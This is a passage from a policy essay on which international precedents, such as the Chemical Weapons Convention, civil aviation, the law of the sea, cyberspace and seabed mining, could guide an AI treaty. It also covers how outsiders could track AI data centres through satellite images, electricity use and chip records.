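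Of the arms-control treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest match for general-purpose AI, because it deals with private firms on state territory whose products are mostly harmless. Al Ramiah and colleagues place it beside the nuclear regime as the strongest precedent for binding rules with inspections. Negotiators would need a list of AI activities with thresholds, such as large training runs, and sites that firms could declare, such as data centres. The convention's test of purpose would be harder to apply to AI. A plant that made nerve agent has unusual equipment and leaves residues that a laboratory can identify long afterwards, but a chip by itself keeps no trace of the programs it has run.

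Governments also gave up less than it seems when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons, had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of them. Syria, which still wanted its weapons, joined in 2013 and kept using them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, while Russia shielded Syria in the Security Council.

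### What inspection added

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the nuclear and chemical systems with three other security agreements: the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear missiles, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, and the Biological Weapons Convention. None of the five governs a place. The paper's main conclusion is that an agreement needs robust verification, and its best evidence is the biological convention, which bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and still ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff until 1991. Western governments learned the programme's size from defectors. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection protocol for the convention, partly to protect companies' secrets and partly because a country could still have hidden banned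 work in undeclared laboratories. AI developers could raise the same objections to inspection.

The record of the treaties with inspectors is more mixed than this contrast suggests. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after the agency's inspectors had missed it. But the inspectors could then go and look, and they found violations. The agency reported them, and years of sanctions and negotiation led to the 2015 deal. The United States left that deal in 2018, and in June 2025 it and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The inspectors had confirmed the accusation, but governments still disagreed about how to respond.

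Wasil and colleagues also draw lessons for the design of an AI body. The nuclear and chemical organisations both reserve seats for countries with advanced industries and spread the rest across regions. Both also help members with peaceful uses of the technology, which gives them a reason to stay. Requiring consensus risks deadlock. Russia, for example, has blocked updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, and the arrangement has no procedure for expelling it.

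A treaty between two powers avoids that problem but depends on the relationship between them. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Of the five cases, this is the most worrying for an American-Chinese treaty on AI, because a dispute unrelated to the missiles ended the inspections. A crisis over Taiwan could end inspections of data centres in the same way.

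### Horowitz and Kahn against the nuclear model

In a June 2025 article for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn argue that seeking a nuclear-style inspectorate for AI is a mistake because AI is so general. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the technology's most important geopolitical use is still the bomb. AI is useful across the whole economy, and even armed forces use it largely for tasks such as supporting decisions. Horowitz and Kahn accept that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but note that a physics doctorate might too, and governments do not regulate doctorates like weapons. That comparison works for a model that explains textbook physics, but less well for one that can do a laboratory's work, since a doctorate takes years and nobody can copy the person who holds it.

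They next argue that AI has no input that can be withheld as plutonium can. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken advanced NVIDIA chips into China, Chinese firms have strong incentives to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. If open-weight models are good enough for most business and military work, a government that controls the most advanced chips will not control the uses that matter. This is a strong argument against trying to stop AI from spreading at all, but a weaker one against a treaty that limits only the largest training runs.

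Finally, Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI gains strategic value by degrees. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so the main question is whether the country has one. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, where better versions are worth more and there is no single step to prevent. But governments have often limited things whose value comes in degrees. The Washington Naval Treaty capped the tonnage of battleships, and the START treaties capped missiles and warheads. Gradual value is a reason to negotiate ceilings, like those in the compute-based treaty designs. Horowitz and Kahn also admit that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Their argument therefore does not rebut the compute-based designs, which are meant above all to prevent that outcome.

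Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies and agreements that manage the safe use of things many people already have. Their examples are the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies, and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Some of these are stricter than the article's tone suggests. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, which is more than most governments require of AI developers.

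### Certifying the regulator

Civil aviation shows how an international body can get governments to follow its standards without enforcing them itself. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 members, sets standards that each government applies to its own airlines. ICAO audits only the governments. It publishes the results of safety audits but shares the results of security audits only with its members. If an airline breaks the rules, all members are supposed to keep it out of their airspace. In 2015, ICAO issued a warning after its auditors found serious failings at Thailand's aviation regulator. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and Thailand spent two years on reforms before ICAO withdrew the warning.

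Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed something similar for AI, which Maas and Villalobos summarise. An international organisation would certify that a country's regulation meets agreed standards. Members would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries and against any country whose supply chains include AI from them. National officials would inspect companies, so companies would have less reason to fear for their secrets. A small group of countries could start the scheme without waiting for the rest. Klein and Patrick give the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It rates countries' rules, and banks then do less business with countries on its blacklist.

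Such a scheme would need capable national regulators, an agreed safety standard and markets that offenders cannot do without. Klein and Patrick add that ICAO oversees one industry, while AI is used in nearly all of them. They also say that ICAO's members are governments, whereas companies lead AI development.

The sanction also affects only what crosses a border. Officials can detain an aircraft when it lands, but a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research sells nothing that another country could refuse, and anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad. The United States and China have home markets large enough for their developers to survive exclusion from foreign ones, and neither country would readily let foreigners assess its regulator. Certification therefore suits the many countries that buy and adapt AI much better than the two that lead in it.

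### Which law of the sea?

The law of the sea is the surprising item on Horowitz and Kahn's list, because it includes the deep-seabed regime. They do not say which part of it they mean, but it is unlikely to be that regime. Part XI of the convention bars anyone without a contract from mining the deep seabed, while Horowitz and Kahn want rules for capabilities that are already widespread. Most of the convention fits that description better. It sets rules for ships, which anyone with enough money can buy, in waters that everyone uses. Each ship's flag state must ensure that it is seaworthy and properly crewed wherever it sails.

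An earlier proposal of theirs, written with the defence analyst Paul Scharre and others, aims to reduce the risk of autonomous weapons starting a conflict by accident. According to Maas and Villalobos, it cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies promised to keep a safe distance from each other's ships and not to simulate attacks on them. That agreement is separate from the convention, but it also regulates conduct and lets both sides keep their ships.

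If this reading is right, the recommendation does not support place-based treaties, since the rules apply to a ship wherever it sails. An AI version would make each government answerable for the models its firms develop, wherever people use them. Developers could then move to countries with lax rules, much as shipowners use flags of convenience. Port inspections have reduced that problem in shipping. European authorities have coordinated these inspections since 1982, and inspectors can detain an unsafe ship under any flag. Governments could likewise test foreign models before admitting them to their markets, though they would again see only the models that developers wanted to sell.

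### Frameworks and overlapping institutions

Governments that cannot yet agree on any of this could start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets goals and general duties, creates a regular conference of the parties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think it may be the most workable form for AI, because rivals could join while they still disagree and settle the details once they understand the risks better.

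The wait between a framework convention and later agreements under it can be long. The climate convention came into force in 1994, its Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The ozone treaties went much faster, with the Montreal Protocol coming into force less than four months after the convention. But a few companies made most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, they could see substitutes coming, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A few companies also make the leading AI models, but nobody has a substitute for them.

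Villalobos and Maas would therefore have the convention include some firm prohibitions from the start, list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and give better market access to those who comply. This design is stronger than the usual framework, but it brings back some of the disagreements that a framework is meant to postpone. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention shows what can happen when governments avoid those disagreements. Villalobos and Maas criticise its exceptions for private actors, national security, defence and work done before a model's release. Together, these exceptions cover most of what an agreement on dangerous AI would be about.

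Klein and Patrick expect a "regime complex" rather than a single treaty. This is a collection of overlapping bodies with none in charge, like the many treaties, funds and agencies that deal with climate change. One body might assess the science and another set standards, each with the members that suit its task. The forecast has held up fairly well. The United Nations General Assembly has decided to create a scientific panel on AI, the G7 has a code of conduct for developers, and China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as the World Internet Conference records. China's proposal also illustrates a danger that Klein and Patrick describe, that a government dissatisfied with one body can set up another.

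Drawing on several models has some merit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which concluded that no single model fits and that the most useful one depends on which risks appear. But having several weak bodies instead of one makes little difference if none of them can send an inspector into a data centre.

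### Where the other precedents fall short

Critics of the Antarctic model object that AI is on state territory, privately owned, already heavily used and easy to copy. The other precedents work well as models for handling the first three features but poorly for handling ease of copying.

| Precedent | State territory and private firms | Heavy civilian use | Copying | What AI would have to supply |
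|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Covers both | Allowed under inspection | No answer, since nobody can copy plutonium | A scarce input with a fixed danger level |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Covers both, through a national authority | Allowed, because the ban is on a purpose | Formulas spread, but production takes materials and equipment | Thresholds, declared sites and some trace of past work |
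| Civil aviation | Covers both, through a national regulator | Allowed if it meets the standards | No answer | Capable regulators and products that a state can turn away |
| Rules for ships | Covers both, through the flag state | Allowed if the ship meets the standards | No answer | A state answerable for each model |
| Framework convention | Depends on the protocols | Depends on the protocols | Depends on the protocols | Enough agreement to write the protocols soon |

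The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for governing something that can be copied. The chemistry of sarin has been in print for decades, but the convention still works because a military stockpile requires precursor chemicals and a factory. Copied model weights would likewise matter less if running a dangerous model required a large data centre. But two ordinary AI servers can be enough, so inspectors would be looking for something much smaller than a factory.

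## Can rules for areas no state owns work on state territory and for private firms?

Data centres give AI a physical location, but they are on the territory of a state. Observers who enter a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia intrude on that territory, unlike observers who enter a research station in Antarctica, where no state's claim to land is generally accepted.

As Krishnamurthy sets out in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* (2025), a state has, in principle, exclusive authority over its own territory, and foreign officials who make an arrest or seize evidence there without permission commit a grave violation. Governments can give that permission by treaty, as most have done for nuclear and chemical inspectors, so nothing in law prevents them from doing the same for AI. Territorial authority matters most when a government leaves a treaty. If a country left the Antarctic Treaty and closed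 its station to observers, most other countries would still not recognise any title to the ice, and foreign expeditions could still land nearby and watch. But a country that left an AI treaty would have an undisputed right to close its data centres to foreigners.

### The attempt to treat the internet as a commons

Like general-purpose AI, the internet runs on machines inside states, but its users feel that they are somewhere else. In the 1990s a number of lawyers and activists thought the law should treat it as a separate place. John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, issued a declaration in 1996 telling governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace.

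Menthe (1998), in *Jurisdiction In Cyberspace*, argued that cyberspace was a fourth "international space" alongside Antarctica, outer space and the high seas. He answered the objection that cyberspace, unlike the other three, is not physical by arguing that a continent, the sky and an ocean have almost nothing physical in common either. They belong together because no state is sovereign there, and courts already use cases about one to decide cases about another. For example, an American court relied on a case about Antarctica when it held that American patent law did not reach foreign spacecraft.

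Menthe argued that law follows nationality where no state rules the territory, as it does with ships and spacecraft. An Antarctic base is likewise under the law of the country that runs it. A web page has no flag, so he proposed giving it the nationality of whoever put it online or controls it. Otherwise, because people can open a page anywhere, it would have to satisfy every country's laws. He imagined a Dane who legally posts lurid photographs from Denmark and then visits the United States, where a local magistrate downloads them, finds them obscene and has him arrested. Under Menthe's theory, the American court would have to release him.

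If the same theory covered AI, a model from an American company would be under American jurisdiction everywhere. Its availability to Europeans would not be enough to let the European Union regulate it. This would suit the country with the most developers and leave the others with little say. It would also bring none of the things that attract people to the three treaties, such as peaceful use and inspection, because those did not follow from the absence of a sovereign and governments had to negotiate them.

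In *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2009), Franzese, then a lawyer in the United States Air Force, rejected the idea of treating cyberspace as an area no state owns. He pointed out that cyberspace needs cables and computers, which fall under the authority of the state where they are, and that online business needs laws that enforce contracts. What people send also has effects where others receive it. He cites French courts that applied French law to a foreign website selling Nazi memorabilia because people in France could open it, which is the kind of result Menthe had wanted to rule out.

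Franzese then identified five features that the recognised global commons share. A treaty governs each one and sets out what people may and may not do there. Each has boundaries, states have given up or at least suspended their claims to it, and no single state could control all of it. He concluded that a commons comes from states sharing their sovereignty, which they had not done for cyberspace.

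Negotiators create four of these features, so their absence in 2009 shows only that nobody had negotiated, and Franzese accepts that states could in theory make cyberspace a commons. His test of boundaries is also too strict, since the Outer Space Treaty would fail it. The last feature does count against AI. Governments gave up claims to the oceans and to space when they could not have enforced them, and Franzese observes that areas a state could reasonably control were unlikely to become commons. No government can control all the AI in the world, but each can control the data centres on its own land, where it has the police and usually some influence over the electricity supply.

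Eichensehr (2015), in *The Cyber-Law of Nations*, took a position between these two, drawing only a "limited analogy" with the high seas, space and Antarctica. She used the older regimes to identify three questions that states must answer: what role private parties should play, whether to adopt a treaty, looser norms or neither, and what armed forces may do. In the older domains, governments governed jointly, by treaty, and with some demilitarisation. For cyberspace she recommended giving private parties a share in governance, relying on norms, and regulating military activity without trying to eliminate it.

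Her questions are useful for AI, where companies run the leading models and armed forces already use them. Her preference for norms is harder to apply. Norms are easier to agree on than a treaty, but a government that suspects its rival of secretly training a forbidden model will want a way to check.

### What governments decided

Governments disagreed with Menthe on the point he had raised. In 2013, a group of government-appointed experts reported to the United Nations that sovereignty applies to what states do online and to the equipment on their territory. Another report repeated this in 2015, and according to *Drawing the Cyber Baseline* the General Assembly endorsed both. Krishnamurthy found that at least 30 national governments had published their views on international law in cyberspace, and that all but Kazakhstan affirmed territorial sovereignty there. He thinks a poor machine translation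 may explain the exception.

Some of these governments had changed their minds. Canada's 2010 cyber security strategy called cyberspace "a global commons", but by 2022 the Canadian government considered it "axiomatic" that sovereignty applied there. A 2005 American defence department strategy, quoted by Franzese, had also listed cyberspace among the global commons.

Governments still disagree about which cyber operations violate another state's sovereignty. New Zealand considers a cyber operation unlawful only if it causes significant harm, while the African Union holds that any unauthorised access to equipment on another state's territory is unlawful, even if it does no harm. On the African Union's view, a government could not lawfully hack into a foreign data centre to see whether a forbidden model was being trained there. It would need the host state's consent, just as it would for a visit.

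Krishnamurthy thinks governments and scholars drew the wrong conclusion from the fact that cables and computers are on state territory. Shipyards are on land too, and nearly every voyage begins and ends on some state's territory, yet the sea has its own law. People treat the sea and outer space as separate domains because they find it useful, and he thinks they could do the same for cyberspace. He accepts that the law does not currently treat cyberspace this way.

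He wants to keep state authority over the internet but limit it, as the law of the sea limits state authority over the ocean. Within twelve nautical miles of its coast, a state is sovereign but must let foreign ships pass through peacefully. Out to 200 miles, it controls the fish and minerals, while other countries may sail, fly and lay cables. Two states can also hold different rights in the same place. In parts of the Bay of Bengal, Bangladesh has the rights to the seabed, while India or Myanmar has the rights to the resources of the water above it. A state that extracts minerals from its continental shelf beyond 200 miles must pay into a fund for other countries.

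For the internet, this would mean that a state kept full sovereignty over the physical equipment on its territory and over sensitive networks, such as those that run power stations. It would have less power over the traffic passing through, and would have to let any two connected devices exchange data unless this threatened its peace, good order or security.

An AI treaty could divide authority in a similar way. The host state would keep control of the building, its staff and nearly everything the chips do, and other parties would have one narrow right, such as checking training runs above an agreed size. A government might find this easier to accept than a clause opening the whole site. But coastal states gained authority from the arrangement at sea. Before 1945, when President Truman claimed the resources of the American continental shelf, they had few recognised rights in the seabed beyond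 a narrow strip of water. States with data centres already have full authority over them and would have to give up some of it. Krishnamurthy's own proposal has the same problem. He wants the 70 or so governments that signed a 2022 declaration in favour of a free and open internet to turn such promises into binding law, which they have yet to do.

Governments rejected the argument that the internet was a commons with no particular location, largely because its hardware was on their territory. That precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make the same argument about AI. People who want to govern AI through chips and data centres point to the same kind of hardware to answer the objection that AI is not a place. In doing so, they also strengthen each host state's claim to authority over AI.

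The same history is much weaker evidence about whether governments would accept common limits on AI. The argument over cyberspace was mainly about whose law applies when no treaty settles the matter. A state that insists on its sovereignty can still sign a treaty and let inspectors in. Fear of losing control of AI may also make governments more willing to accept limits. They worried about viruses, spies and criminals on the internet, but few thought the network itself might escape human control. Britain's prime minister now gives the risk that AI could do so as the reason for an agreement.

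### Firms with more money than their regulators

Companies own most of the large data centres and train most of the leading models. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024, up from 60 per cent the year before. An AI treaty would therefore need governments to impose its rules on firms that often know far more about the technology than the governments do.

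Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) describes how large this gap has become. Industry estimates put capital spending by the biggest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026. The European Union allotted €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act, less than those companies would spend in a day. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, £100 million over two years, and the major laboratories spend more than that in a week. The digital industry reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels alone in 2025, over 50 per cent more than four years earlier.

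Comparing budgets in this way exaggerates the problem. Most of the cloud companies' money goes on buildings and chips, which a regulator can inspect without building its own. The shortages of people and powers that Chatham House describes are more serious. Regulators cannot hire enough technical staff to match the industry, and most lack the computers to test a leading model on their own. They depend on developers' reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. They also cannot force companies to hand over all their training data, model designs and safety results, because the companies treat them as trade secrets. An international inspectorate that drew its staff and information from such regulators would start with the same weaknesses.

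Simon Chesterman argued earlier, in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, that governments let this happen because those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. Companies profit from releasing stronger models with few restrictions. Governments that could restrain them worry that the work will move abroad, and small countries mostly have to accept the rules that others make. The movement of talent has added to the companies' advantage. The share of new American AI doctoral graduates going into industry rose from about 20 per cent to around 70 per cent in the two decades before he wrote.

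Chesterman proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021, but he thinks the structure of international organisations may be its greatest obstacle. Their members are states, which often strongly oppose direct participation by companies. Chesterman later noted that the UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, merely encouraged the private sector to obey applicable laws. He sees two possible remedies, giving companies a seat or making them smaller. Only China has managed to break up its technology companies. Its campaign between 2020 and 2023 cut their share value by trillions of dollars and split Alibaba into six.

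Companies' lack of seats is probably less of an obstacle than Chesterman suggests. Airlines have no vote in the International Civil Aviation Organization and chemical companies have none under the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet both follow the rules governments agreed there because national law requires it. Chesterman also compares the technology companies' power with that of the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of the world's trade and had its own army. But the British government took over the company's rule in India in 1858, when it decided the arrangement had failed. Governments can usually restrain even very powerful companies if they want to, so the greater risk to a treaty is a government that sides with its own company.

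### A mining company with Washington's support

The deep seabed is a good place to look for this danger because its regime already covers companies and has no territorial obstacle.

The Metals Company, based in Vancouver, spent years exploring the Pacific seabed under contracts from the International Seabed Authority, with Nauru and Tonga as sponsors. In 2025, while the Authority's members were still negotiating the rules for commercial mining, the company turned to the United States. It applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, a 1980 American law on mining in international waters. In November 2026 the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision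 Next Month* (2026).

The American government has encouraged such applications and sped up its permits because it wants secure supplies of critical raw materials, as Edstrom explains in *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits* (2026). Other firms have followed. Schuler reports in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. cleared an early stage of the same process in June.

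Opponents object to the American route as well as to the mining. *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) describes the American policy as a way for companies to bypass United Nations protections. The Deep Sea Mining Campaign asked the American government to reject TMC's application (Lowrey, *We told the US government to reject TMC's deep sea mining application*, 2026). Conservation groups sued in September after NOAA certified the exploration application, arguing that the agency had failed to publish the environmental studies and other documents behind it (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). They based the case on the American mining law's own requirements for openness. The Convention on the Law of the Sea, which does not bind the United States,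 gave them a much weaker basis for a case.

The fact that no state owns the seabed has therefore not protected the regime. Once a company found a powerful state outside the convention, it could seek permission to mine without the Authority's approval. The company's parent is Canadian, and Canada belongs to the convention, but the firm applied through a subsidiary in the United States. An AI developer could try the same thing through a subsidiary in a country outside an AI treaty, if that country could supply enough chips and electricity.

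Members of the seabed regime still have some leverage, because they can refuse to recognise title to minerals mined outside its rules. That could make the metal hard to sell or process in their countries. Closing markets to AI models from outside a treaty would have less effect, because a developer can use its model in its own country, whereas a mining company has to sell its metal.

The dispute also counts against the idea that companies are now beyond the control of states. The Metals Company's shares were up 13 per cent on the morning it announced when to expect the decision. Investors evidently believed it needed a government's permission even to work in waters no government owns.

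The seabed case would be a closer guide to AI if the United States had joined the regime and then defied it. Instead, the United States stayed out from the start, so the case shows what can happen when the country whose companies are most eager to proceed never joins, as might happen with an AI treaty. The dispute may be part of a wider trend. In *The Future of Frontiers*, Shackelford finds that the principle of the common heritage of mankind is under increasing stress as governance moves away from treaties negotiated through the United Nations.

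### National laws already reach the developers

One answer is that governments can regulate AI companies without any theory about commons. The companies' offices, employees, bank accounts and customers are all subject to some country's law. Chesterman makes the related point in the Just Security essay that existing laws can deal with most uses of AI most of the time. The European Union and three American states have now added rules for the developers of the most capable models.

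| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Since August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
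| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
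| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The Paypers, a trade publication, compares the three state laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois audits are the first any state has required of large frontier developers.

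The EU's law applies wherever the provider is based, so the Commission can regulate an American model because Europeans use it. Menthe's theory would have denied the Commission this kind of authority. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example, trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be well above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

These powers address part of Chatham House's complaint. Since August, the Commission has not needed a developer's goodwill to test a model, although it still needs people who can do the testing. Companies also obey orders that cost them a great deal, as Anthropic did when the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend its most capable models.

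National law is weaker where an international agreement would matter most. The EU's AI Act does not apply to military, defence or national security uses, or to research and testing before a model reaches the market. It may therefore not cover a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers. California's law does cover some internal use, by requiring large developers to send state authorities summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. None of the four laws limits how capable a model may become. The American laws mostly require a company to write and publish its own safety rules and to report when something goes wrong.

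They may not last, either. Chatham House reports that President Trump has sought to prevent US states from regulating AI, and that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the EU's rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

A treaty could build on these laws by requiring each party to have one, much as a state that sponsors a seabed miner must make the miner comply. This would cover the firms without giving them seats in an international body, and would leave ordinary enforcement to officials who already have authority over the territory. But it would not by itself reassure a rival. Chinese officials can read the safety framework that an American company publishes, but not the confidential reports it sends to an office in California. Each country would have to trust the other's authorities to act on such reports.

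### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to put AI hardware in orbit, which no state owns. Solar panels can work there almost without interruption, and a data centre needs no land. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an NVIDIA H100 chip in November 2025, and Google plans to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. A data centre needs far more than one H100, but if the companies' plans succeed, large numbers of AI chips would come under the Outer Space Treaty.

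Putting a data centre in orbit would change little about which state has authority over it. A satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, so an American data centre in orbit would still be subject to American law, much as jurisdiction follows nationality in Menthe's theory.

A data centre in orbit would be harder to inspect than one on the ground. The space treaty gives no right to inspect objects in orbit, so other countries would have no more right to examine a data centre there than one in Texas, and inspectors would find it far harder to reach. An AI treaty that covered such satellites would do better to have inspectors count the chips before launch, while the satellite was still on some state's territory.

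## Can outsiders see AI development?

Inspectors would have to count the chips before launch because tracking a satellite reveals little about what is inside it. Missile-warning satellites can detect the heat of a rocket almost anywhere on Earth, and the American military tracks tens of thousands of objects in orbit and publishes the paths of most of them. Under a 1975 convention, states also register launched objects with the United Nations. In February 2022 Russia launched a satellite called Cosmos 2553, which American officials later linked to the suspected nuclear weapon against satellites. Russia says the satellite is testing instruments under high radiation. Anyone can look up its orbit, but other governments have no right to inspect what it carries.

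Outsiders can also find a large data centre and estimate its size without learning what its chips are doing. This may not count heavily against an AI treaty, because the checks in Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed are weaker in practice than the treaty texts suggest.

### How often anyone looks

COMNAP (2017), the council of managers of national Antarctic programmes, listed 115 stations, camps and other facilities in Antarctica that were open or temporarily closed. Observers have made close to 400 inspection visits under the Antarctic Treaty, counting each station, ship or other site separately. That is about six a year, a rate at which an average facility would be visited roughly once every twenty years.

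Antarctic stations can go decades without an inspection. Australian teams have carried out inspections 12 times since 1963, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. When one of them reached the French station Dumont d'Urville in December 2023, nobody had inspected it since 1995, and nobody had ever inspected the French supply ship L'Astrolabe. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections* describes a visit to Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, which no observer had entered since 1983. The United States carried out no inspections for eight years before February 2020, when an American team visited an Italian, a South Korean and a Chinese station, HSToday reported.

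The Australian team that went to Molodezhnaya found a high level of compliance. This is probably partly because countries can visit any Antarctic station without permission, and partly because few governments have wanted to break the rules. Twenty-eight years passed between the two inspections of Dumont d'Urville. Such infrequent inspections would be useless for AI, because a developer working in 90-day training runs could complete more than a hundred in a row in that time.

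The checks on space and the seabed are even weaker. States have the right to visit each other's stations on the Moon, but they have never used it because no station has been built. The International Seabed Authority monitors its 31 exploration contracts mainly through annual reports that the contractors write, although its standard terms let its inspectors board their ships. Large ships broadcast their positions, so outsiders can see where a contractor is working, but not what its equipment is doing 4,000 metres below.

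All three regimes have lasted with little inspection, but an AI treaty probably could not. However, outsiders have better evidence about AI development than critics suggest when they describe software as invisible.

### Satellite images

Most public evidence on AI data centres comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on chips, models and computing sites. Its analysts start with news reports, company announcements and existing databases, then look for each site in satellite images. AI chips produce so much heat that most modern data centres have large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Rows of backup generators and a nearby substation also help analysts distinguish data centres from warehouses and factories.

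Analysts can also estimate roughly how many chips are inside from the cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this they estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure.

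The method can also produce large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. They try to catch such errors by comparing sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, their six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

American permits are very useful to outsiders tracking data centers, because companies normally need an air-quality permit to install diesel generators, and local authorities often put the documents online. Other countries publish less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that satellite images are a valuable independent check because analysts cannot rely only on permits and what companies publish. This check matters even more for a treaty, because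 a government that wanted to mislead its rivals could control the documents but could not stop satellites from photographing the sites.

### Electricity

Data centres use about 4 per cent of the electricity in the United States, according to *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026). The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database could together draw 19.6 gigawatts at full capacity, more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. A company can hardly connect one of these sites to the grid without the electricity supplier knowing.

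Smaller electrical loads are less distinctive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that a data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines look similar in the records, and the American government has identified 137 of them. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly look into every site in the first group, but they would need some reason beyond electricity use to pick out a site in the second.

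A foreign government can photograph a building by satellite without asking the host country, but it usually needs that country's cooperation to see detailed electricity records, and that country may be the one under suspicion.

### Chip records

Chip records can show outsiders how much computing power exists even when they don't know where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales by the largest designers, including NVIDIA, Google and Huawei, from financial reports, company statements and press coverage. Most of its estimates have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100s that could do as many operations per second.

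Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million AI chips. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of these, or 78 per cent, to the company that owned them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when a chip's owner is known, an inspector would still have to find out which building the chip is in.

Smuggling widens the gap. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought AI chips into China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

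These estimates come from outsiders who have no power to demand information. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the main chip producers hand over detailed production and sales records. Inspectors would subtract the chips at declared sites from the total and look for the rest, with satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution. Producers' records should be far more accurate than estimates from financial reports, but they would not show where a chip went after a second or third owner resold it.

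### What the public databases miss

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented the database with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 per cent. That leaves about 54 per cent missing, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 21 to 70 per cent. Coverage has roughly tripled, but the rest may be harder to find because analysts found the giant sites first and the remainder probably includes many small ones.

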